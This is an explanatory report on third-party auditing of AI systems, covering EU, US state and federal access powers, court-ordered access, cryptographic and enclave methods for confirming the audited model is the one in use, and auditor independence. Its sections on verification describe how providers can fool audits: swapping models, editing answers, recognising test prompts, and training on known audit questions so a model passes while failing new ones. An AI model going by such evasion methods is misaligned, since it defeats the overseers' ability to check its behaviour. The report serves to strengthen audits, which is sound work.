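The European Commission has the widest power of access now in force. It covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model on either of two grounds. The Office can check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information already supplied is insufficient, or investigate risks on a European scale from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office would normally ask for information first, and that a provider that refuses either an information request or access to the model faces a fine.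 The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 mentions source code and "further appropriate technical means" without saying what those means are. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted in July, lets the Commission ask for the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

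The July rules also let the Commission require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's work, so that the provider doesn't learn the private test questions. Outside evaluators have struggled to negotiate this protection.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, choosing them from a standing list, the scientific panel or a public procurement procedure. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all made agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, so some of the most experienced evaluators now have ties that the Commission would have to consider. Under the rules, such ties don't automatically disqualify them.

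On paper, Article 92 gives the Commission far better access than the investigators of the Hugging Face incident had. But the power is only four months old, and as of early December 2026 the Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under it. Article 92 also does not require the Commission to publish its findings, so a customer may learn nothing even from a thorough evaluation.

### What the Code of Practice promises

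The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and commits signatories to giving outsiders two kinds of access.

Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for the most serious risks before release. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, they promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its reasoning text, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission,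 and not to take legal action against evaluators who follow basic rules, such as leaving users' data alone.

These terms would meet several of the demands that evaluators have made of developers. But the signatory decides how many evaluators are "adequate" and sets the criteria for choosing them. A rejected evaluator can complain to the AI Office but has no right to access under the Code. The promised access is mostly grey-box, which lets evaluators look for dangerous answers that a filter blocks but gives them no general right to fine-tune the model.

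### Audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, already gives private auditors a right of access. This right applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Under Article 37, each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the law, which include assessing and reducing the risks from the algorithms that choose what users see.

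The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer oral and written questions, and not hamper or unduly influence the audit. The auditor gives a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the auditor could not examine some element or reach a conclusion on it, the report must explain why. The platform then publishes the report but may remove confidential information.

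These audits have taken place every year since the first reports came out in late 2024, so platforms have had to comply with the access right repeatedly. But in the first reports, some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which left readers without an audit opinion where compliance was most in doubt. An auditor who can't get evidence can say so in the report, but only the Commission can fine the platform for failing to provide it.

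The requirement to explain missing evidence is the part of the law most worth copying. Meeting it takes little effort, and a reader who knows that an auditor never saw the results of a platform's experiments on its recommendation algorithm will put less weight on a "positive" verdict about that algorithm.

### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most capable AI models, but only Illinois requires an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The governor signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. The audits start in January 2028 and cover developers that have more than $500 million in revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

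The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer must publish. To protect secrets or security, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, impose confidentiality, and require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises. The audit report must describe what kind of information the auditor reviewed.

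The law does not mention interviews with staff or access to the model, and an auditor and a developer could disagree over whether "materials" includes the model or means documents. Documents alone may be enough for checking compliance, since the auditor mainly has to find out whether the developer did what its published safety framework promised. But as the pymetrics audit showed, a written procedure is easier to judge after watching an employee follow it. The state will be little help in noticing what is missing, because it too receives a redacted copy of the report, though the developer must describe and justify each redaction.

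A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The penalty is negligible for the largest developers, so the law relies on their wish to avoid publicly breaking it.

Other states have passed laws about auditors rather than access. California's SB 813 creates a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, effective 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. McNerney, its sponsor. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry and bars unregistered firms from offering or carrying out AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to study how to license auditors.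 These laws may produce better auditors, but a registered auditor will still need the developer's permission for access.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would go much further. Six House members from both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports "parts of" the bill, including the audits, but did not endorse all of it. The company had not previously supported a federal requirement of this kind. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached a vote of the full House.

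The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of examination. One is an annual compliance audit, required of any developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years. The auditor would have a right to timely access to "materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information reasonably necessary. This wording clearly covers staff and models, which the Illinois law does not. The developer could still require the auditor to read material on site and limit the notes they take.

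Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate and report at least every six months. It would have similar access, but the developer's security rules would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier would have to disclose any material limit on what it could see in its report, which would go to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer couldn't remove the disclosure first.

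The bill also proposes a criterion that auditors have lacked for judging whether safeguards are adequate. Safeguards would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Two competent verifiers applying this criterion to the same model could still disagree, because nobody can reliably estimate either the benefits or the risk.

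Developers could pay up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued, so refusing access for 90 days could cost up to $90 million. The bill would give auditors clearer access, but in return it would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for auditing catastrophic risks, including stricter ones. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets of this provision. The bill would also cover a different set of companies. For example, a young laboratory that spends billions and earns $100 million is outside the Illinois law but would fall under the federal one.

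### The White House accord

The September 2026 accord between the White House and six companies covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as several layers of review, in which companies would first review themselves, outside auditors would follow, and boards would then examine the auditors' reports (IANS, 2026, *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence*).

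The accord at first had no deadlines. In early December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) names the six companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and points out that the audits have no completion deadline.

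The published commitments don't specify what the auditor may see. A company could keep its promise by letting an auditor examine its weights and training logs, or by hiring a firm on 31 December to read its safety policy. The deadline still helps auditors, because a company that has publicly promised to hire one within weeks would find it hard to refuse reasonable terms. A firm with a good reputation should ask for those terms before it signs.

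### Access through the courts

Courts can order access to a system that no regulator has examined, but only if somebody's case depends on it. In two American criminal cases about secret software, the courts reached different results.

Eric Loomis, the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016), pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison after seeing a report that rated him a high risk. The report came from COMPAS, the tool that ProPublica criticised. The developer treated the way COMPAS weighs its factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy without knowing how the tool had calculated it.

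The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers that went into the score and that the score was not the deciding factor. It required future reports to warn judges about the tool's limits, including the secrecy of its method. The first reason is weak, because an applicant scored by the toy hiring model could confirm the six skills and the 25 years since graduation without discovering that the model subtracts 0.1 for each year.

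*State v. Pickett* (2021) concerned TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. New Jersey prosecutors wanted to use its results in their murder case against Corey Pickett. The defence asked for the source code to check whether the program was reliable. The program's developer offered to let the defence read the code under supervision and take handwritten notes, provided the defence accepted liability of $1 million for mishandling the material. The developer also argued that a review was impractical because reading the 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

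The appeals court ordered disclosure under a protective order, which lets experts examine secret material but forbids them to share it or use it for any other purpose. The company's arithmetic was correct but irrelevant, because reviewers don't read every line at the same pace. Eight people found serious faults in Sequoia's voting machines in about six weeks, although the machines had more than 800,000 lines of code.

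The rulings differ partly because of timing. Pickett's lawyers asked for access before trial, when the court still had to decide whether the program was reliable enough to use as evidence. Loomis was challenging a sentence he had already received, in which the score was one factor among several. Neither ruling binds other states. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a conviction that relied on TrueAllele even though the defence had not seen its code.

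*Pickett* is also easier to apply to ordinary software like TrueAllele than to a model that learned from data. A defendant challenging a risk score from such a model would need the weights, the training data or permission to run many test cases. The reasoning in *Pickett* supports requests for these too, but the court did not have to decide whether to grant them.

Civil claimants can use the courts in a similar way. American procedure lets each side demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, so Derek Mobley's lawyers can ask Workday for records of how its tools scored applicants. A judge can order that secret material be kept confidential. The process is slow and expensive, and what the experts learn may never become public.

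### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Who gets access | Access specified | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex VII | Law, but product duties not yet in force | Notified bodies | Documents, datasets and premises; the trained model as a last resort | Covers few stand-alone systems |
| AI Act, Article 74 | Law, but product duties not yet in force | National authorities | Documents and datasets; source code on two conditions | No mention of weights |
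| AI Act, Article 92 | In force since August 2026; no announced use found | The Commission and its experts | Weights, code, hosting computers, employee-level access | No duty to publish findings |
| Code of Practice | Voluntary | Evaluators whom signatories accept | Most capable version, reasoning text, version with fewest safeguards | Signatories choose the evaluators |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | In force and used yearly | Auditors whom the platform hires | All relevant data, premises and answers to questions | Very large platforms and search engines only |
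| Illinois law | Law; audits start in 2028 | Auditors whom the developer hires | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Compliance only; no mention of staff or models |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Compliance auditors and licensed verifiers | Materials, records, staff and systems | Not law |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Auditors whom the companies hire | None | No access terms or date for finishing |
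| Court order | Used case by case | The parties and their experts | Whatever the judge considers relevant | Requires a lawsuit or prosecution |

### Claims beyond an auditor's legal reach

Outside a lawsuit, no auditor in the United States can yet compel a developer to show that its safeguards against catastrophe are adequate. The Illinois audits will check compliance, and only the FRONTIER Act would require a judgement of adequacy. Neither covers smaller developers. A start-up that sells a single hiring tool may face a bias audit in New York City, but the audit requirement gives the auditor no right to see the model.

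It is also hard to use the law to check claims about models that a company uses only internally. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply once a company puts a model on the EU market, so the Commission may have no power over one that is never released. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on such a model. The Illinois law covers internal use, but the audits it requires from 2028 will check only whether the developer followed its own framework.

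The AI Act excludes systems built or used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and the FRONTIER Act's would too. None of the audit laws in the table therefore covers a claim that a military targeting system rarely mistakes civilians for soldiers.

Legal powers also can't recover evidence that nobody kept. Filter logging was off for Anthropic's contractors, so even an inspector with every power in the table would have had no such logs to examine.

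## Confirming that the audited system is the one in use

An auditor with full legal access can still end up testing something other than the system customers use. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example. To be sold in the United States, they had to meet a limit on nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air. They passed the official test, in which a car runs on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust.

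In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University, working for a research non-profit, measured the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them, but Californian regulators found that the repaired cars still polluted too much. In September 2015, the company admitted that the engine software recognised the official test and fully controlled emissions only during it. Academic researchers later found that the software did this by comparing the distance the car had covered over time with the schedule of the test.

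Laboratory tests showed that Volkswagen's engine could run cleanly, but road tests showed that it didn't do so in ordinary use. A faulty part could have explained the difference, and only inspecting the software revealed that Volkswagen had made it deliberately. Similarly, an AI auditor who tests whatever the developer supplies learns how that system can behave, but not whether the system in use behaves the same way.

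A dishonest developer can give auditors a different model from the one in use, or give them the right one and edit its answers. Staff can also mix up audit results or release the wrong version by accident (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, *Attestable Audits*, 2025).

### What answers alone can't reveal

An online service can lie when it explains its decisions, just as a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their race can blame their shoes. Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) proved in *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem* that nobody can detect such a lie from a single explanation. Two explanations may reveal the lie by contradicting each other, but the paper reported that such pairs are hard to find.

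*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about whole audits. A company with a flexible enough model can always pass an audit based on answers alone without losing much accuracy, even if the regulator knows the type of model. An auditor can compare the answers with outside information, such as what a good model would say, but should keep that information private. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proves that a company can appear both fair and honest if it knows what the auditor will compare its answers with.

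A company can also improve only the part of its service that the auditor is watching. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The service then appeared to the regulators to have fewer scam advertisements than it did.

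Very few changed answers can reverse a result. If n is the number of people in the smaller group, a dishonest vendor has to change at least

(true gap − allowed gap) × n

answers. In the earlier example, with 400 applicants in each age group, the hiring tool had a gap of seven points when the limit was five. Changing eight of the 800 answers would be enough to pass.

The auditor can send some requests whose answers they already know, perhaps from an ordinary customer's account. If the vendor changes a share s of its answers and can't tell these requests from the rest, the auditor will catch at least one changed answer among k such requests with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. With 20 such requests and 1 per cent of answers changed, the probability is only 18 per cent.

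Godinot and colleagues therefore propose hiding the audit among other requests. Suppose the vendor must answer 8,000 requests and commit to its answers before the auditor looks at any. The auditor then retrieves 800 of the answers by private information retrieval, a method of looking up database entries without revealing which ones. Because the vendor doesn't know which 800 will count, it would need to change about 200 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of passing. The auditor would then catch it about 40 per cent of the time with the 20 known answers, and about 80 per cent of the time with 60.

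### Comparing two sets of answers

Customers face the same problem, since they may pay for one model and get another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the likely substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy with less precise weights, a fine-tuned variant, or another company's model. Statistical tests can detect some of these substitutions from the text of the answers.

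*API-TAIL* (2026), from the firm TokenRhythm Technologies, describes one such test. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model, and uses it to calculate how surprising each answer is. The surprisal of a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave it. For the whole answer,

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

If answers from the advertised model have an expected total surprisal of 80, calculated from the model's own probabilities, with a standard deviation of 10, an answer that scores 115 has a z-score of 3.5. The advertised model would rarely produce an answer with a score that high.

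Honest providers also affect the scores when they adjust randomness, add hidden instructions or discourage repetition. These choices tend to shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces a few answers that stand out. The auditor therefore finds the randomness setting that brings the average z closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. The provider fails if that count is higher than the advertised model would produce under any of 16 to 19 honest configurations.

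The researchers tried this on two open models with 27 billion and 31 billion weights, using 200 requests per audit. They simulated providers that secretly sent 10 per cent of requests to a cheaper model. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and settings, the test detected the switch at least 69 per cent of the time, and the median was 99 per cent. Among 26 honest services, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 per cent. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

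The test failed badly in one case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. It never caught a provider that swapped 10 per cent of the answers, and it caught one that swapped 25 per cent only 7 per cent of the time. A pass is therefore weak evidence against a swap between two similar versions, which is the kind most likely to happen by accident.

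Customers can't run this test on a closed model such as Claude because they don't have the weights. An auditor with white-box access could collect answers from the public product and score them on the developer's computers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a provider that recognises unusual test prompts can send just those to the right model, so the auditor's requests should look like ordinary ones. Access to scores or internals also helps auditors detect edited answers, which Goyal and colleagues could not do from final decisions alone.

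### Fixing a model with a commitment

A developer can publish a model file's hash to prove later that the file hasn't changed. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. If the developer publishes the hash in March, an auditor who sees the file in June can calculate the hash again and compare the two.

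A published hash that binds the developer in this way is called a commitment. The developer adds a long random number to a secret file before hashing it, so that the hash reveals nothing about the file. Commitments work for models of any size and require almost no resources. The auditor needs to trust only the hash function, which banks and governments also rely on.

However, the hash identifies a file, and customers can't see which file produces the answers they get. The hash also changes if the developer does no more than convert the weights to a more compact format. Schnabl and colleagues address the second problem by having a secure computer do the conversion and sign a statement that links the old and new hashes.

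### Proving an answer without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show, without revealing the weights, that a committed model produced a particular answer. Checking the proof takes far less work than running the model. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and the result of a multiplication can be checked without repeating it. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C, where each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation takes a billion small multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of 1,000 numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes three million. If any number in C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Modern proof systems apply similar random checks to committed numbers that the checker never sees.

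Until recently, these proofs were too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, an earlier system, at 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a response came from the model a provider had committed to. Solberg's *Sable* (2026), which describes a rival system, reports that FlashProve handled Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with about 400 billion weights. Researchers used a computer to prove FlashProve's protocol correct, but they tested the programs that implement it without proving them correct.

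Each Sable proof covers every token of a reply, including the random choices, while FlashProve by default checks one token per proof and never checks random choices. Sable proved a 4,096-token text on a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds, for about six cents. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open models.

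Both systems prove computations done by a simplified copy of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's copy of the 32-billion-weight model chose the same next token as the original in 86.3 per cent of positions. If the provider serves customers the original, a proof about the copy doesn't cover what they receive. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) identifies this as the main weakness of such systems. Song also puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the same text.

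Song's alternative checks the original model's calculations and any hidden instructions, but only for a random sample of the work. At its default settings, a provider could do just under half the work wrongly and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples, which take more time. Song's largest complete tests used models with up to 4 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also uses sampling, which cut proving time to milliseconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a single run of sampled proofs on a model with 70 billion weights.

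An auditor usually cares more about a test result than a single answer. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme in *zkLLMPoT* in which the auditor first chooses the measure and the pass mark, and the developer commits to the model. The auditor chooses the test questions only after that, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then proves the score. The measure could be the difference in error between two groups, which would suit the hiring tool. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main calculations took 131 seconds to prove, but Liang and colleagues timed these separately rather than running a complete proof.

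### Proving what data a model learned from

None of these proofs shows what data a model learned from. ZkAudit, a 2024 system, addresses this in two stages, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). First, the developer commits to the training data and the weights, and proves that training on those data produced those weights. Auditors can then request the result of almost any calculation on the committed data and weights, with a proof that it is correct. ZkAudit worked on an image classifier and a recommendation model, according to *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), and could check for copyrighted material or signs of censorship.

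ZkAudit could check the vendor's claim that its training data contain no records of its customers' applicants by proving that no committed record matches a list of those applicants. The matching would have to allow for changed names and formats. Otherwise, the proof could be correct even if the data included applicants whose details had been changed. The proof also could not show that the vendor had described the sources of its data honestly.

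Nobody can yet prove that a large language model was trained on a committed dataset. Training repeats a calculation many thousands of times, and each repetition needs its own proof. Liang and colleagues cite a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one repetition for a fairly small image model. At that speed, proving 100,000 repetitions would take almost three years. Simpler models are more promising. *ZKBoost* (2026) presents a method for proving that a model made of decision trees came from a committed dataset. Many tools that score people from a table of facts, such as income or years of experience, use such models.

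### Running the test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The auditor and the developer can each put secret data into it, run a test and receive only the result.

Both sides need to know what software is running inside the enclave before they can trust it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software and signs the hash with this key, a step called attestation. Each side sends its encrypted secret only after checking the signature and confirming that the hash matches the software it agreed to.

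Schnabl and colleagues use enclaves both to audit a model and to check it when customers use it later. The first enclave tests the model and publishes a signed record that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the score. When a customer sends a request, another enclave loads the model, checks that its hash matches the published record and signs the answer. The customer then knows that the answer came from the tested model, which the audit record alone would not show.

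Their 2025 prototype ran a compressed model with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors, because that type of enclave couldn't use GPUs. It cost 21.7 times as much as normal use of a GPU. Newer GPUs have removed most of that overhead. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of about 1 to 3 per cent for a model with 229 billion weights, although badly configured software could raise that to 30 to 40 per cent. The largest model they tested had 397 billion weights. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, and measured speed but didn't test security.

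In August 2026, AVERI used a GPU enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that no model had seen before, according to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026). Google didn't see the prompts and AVERI didn't see the weights. The paper reports that the legal agreements and code review were harder than the computing.

The pilot relied heavily on trusting Google, which owned the model, rented out the computer and ran the service that verified the attestation. AVERI also accepted some Google code that it could not inspect, because replacing that code was too difficult. The arrangement protects well against test questions leaking into training data by accident, but it is weaker evidence against deliberate cheating because Google controls too many of the parts. Using an outside cloud company and an independent verification service would make the evidence stronger.

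The computer's location also matters, because a developer that keeps the enclave in its own data centre has physical access to it. In 2025, researchers demonstrated two attacks that require such access and extract secrets from enclaves through a device attached to the computer's memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

| Check | What it can prove | What the auditor must trust | Cost | Largest model handled |
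|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison | That some answers probably came from another model | That the provider doesn't recognise the test | Under 16 cents in fees and up to eight GPU-minutes per audit | 31 billion weights |
| Commitment | That a file is the one the developer fixed earlier | The hash function | Almost nothing | Any size |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a committed model gave an answer | The cryptography and the checking software | About 71 to 93 times normal processing | About 400 billion weights, as a whole-number copy |
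| Proof of training | That committed data produced a model | The cryptography and the description of the data | About 15 minutes per training step for a small image model | Far smaller than current language models |
| Secure enclave | That agreed software ran a test on a particular model | The chip maker, the data centre and any code nobody inspected | About 1 to 3 per cent if well configured | 397 billion weights in speed tests; Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an audit |

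For most audits in 2026, a commitment combined with a well-placed enclave is the most practical choice. Zero-knowledge proofs require less trust, but few buyers will pay 70 times the normal computing cost for every answer. To reduce that cost, a provider could commit to all its answers and prove only a few that the customer later picks at random.

### Correct proofs of bad tests

None of these methods improves a poor test. Volkswagen's laboratory results were accurate measurements of the exhaust during the test, but they were a poor indication of emissions on the road.

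In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a valid cryptographic proof can mislead. In their experiment, the developer knew the audit's questions beforehand and prepared the training data to suit them. The resulting model provably scored over 99 per cent on those questions but less than 30 per cent on new questions of the same kind. Of nine published audit schemes they examined, six were at least partly vulnerable to this kind of manipulation.

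As a remedy, Luck and colleagues propose that the auditor use fresh questions independent of both the model and its training data. The developer should commit to the model before seeing any of the questions, as in Liang and colleagues' scheme. An auditor who reuses a test after the developer has learned much of it loses this protection, even if the proof is new.

New test questions can still be poorly chosen. A vendor could validly prove that its hiring tool shows only a small gap between age groups on invented applicants who are unlike real ones, so the auditor has to justify the choice of test separately from the proof.

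### When findings expire

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change the model, the software around it and the way people use it. A system can also change during a study. Godinot and colleagues give the example of research into political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the algorithm changed without notice.

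Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. Different changes affect different findings:

| Change | Findings in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained weights | Everything about behaviour and abilities | All tests of the model |
| A changed filter | What the product refuses | Attacks on the product, but not tests of the model without filters |
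| A new tool, such as a web browser | What the model cannot do | Tests of abilities, with the tool switched on |
| New hidden instructions or a new cut-off score | Error gaps and refusals | Tests of outcomes at the new settings |
| A compressed copy of the model | Results close to a limit | The same test on both copies |
| A different group of users | Average results | A fresh sample of real cases |
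| A newly published attack | How well safeguards resist misuse | The new attack, on every product that may be affected |
| A serious incident | Any finding that made the incident seem unlikely | An investigation, then the tests that missed the problem |

New tools are easy to overlook because the model's weights stay the same. An auditor may find that a model can't carry out a cyberattack when it can only write text. If the vendor then lets it run programs and read the results, it can try an attack, see what went wrong and try again. The earlier finding still applies to the model without tools, but customers no longer use that version.

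Attestation can detect many of these changes automatically. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose public policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its hidden instructions. If an enclave reports a hash that doesn't match an approved version, the auditor knows that something has changed. The hash doesn't show whether the change matters, because correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions alters the hash as much as replacing the instructions would.

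A full audit after every small change would be too expensive, so the auditor can start with a short test. For the hiring tool, this might be the 480 pairs of résumés used to estimate the effect of graduation year to within two percentage points. If the auditor uses a new set of pairs each time, the margin of error for the difference between two tests is about 2.8 points (2 × √2). A rise in the measured effect from one point to two could therefore easily be chance, but a rise from one to five would justify a full audit. Reusing the same pairs gives a more precise comparison, but only if the vendor hasn't learned to recognise them.

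The purchase contract should require the vendor to report the changes in the table before they take effect, with an exception for urgent security fixes. The employer also has to track its own changes, such as a new cut-off score or a different kind of vacancy, because the vendor may not notice them. Some changes will go unreported, and an auditor can reliably rule out deliberate deception only at AAL-4, which isn't yet achievable, so each finding also needs an expiry date. A year may be reasonable for a finding about how a company approves its releases, but it is too long for one about the behaviour of a model that the vendor updates every month.

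## Keeping the auditor independent and reporting the findings

An auditor with good access, a sound test and the right version of the system can still report a result that is too favourable. An audit involves many small judgements, such as whether a borderline answer counts as harmful or whether a strange result deserves another week of work. An auditor who depends on the developer has a reason to settle each one in the developer's favour, and may do so without noticing, even if they would never falsify a result for money.

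### What an auditor can lose

Developers usually choose their own auditors and often pay them. Chen (2026) reports in *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* that Anthropic chose Accenture. Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

Even if a contract rules out a fee that depends on the result, the auditor may still hope for more work from the client. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $100,000 a year from one client and could keep that client for another five years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the client from 10 to 50 per cent, it costs the auditor 0.4 × $500,000, or $200,000, in expected profit, which is twice what the auditor makes from a year's audit.

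Auditors who take no money from developers may still need their goodwill. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators must stay on good terms with a developer to see its next model, which can tempt them to soften a conclusion. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident admitted that a similar worry had influenced some of their judgement calls. The pressure is weaker on organisations that also do other work. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone at Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten Redwood's existence.

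Friendship can compromise an auditor's independence, as money can. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But embedded auditors also see evidence that visitors would miss. An audit firm can reduce the risk of capture by rotating its staff and having colleagues who never worked on site review the draft.

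### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix these incentives comes from Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, the state has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

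Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the system worked badly. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. They chose about half at random for a new system with four changes:

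- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20 per cent of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. The researchers called these repeat visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

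Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, whose auditors didn't expect it. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

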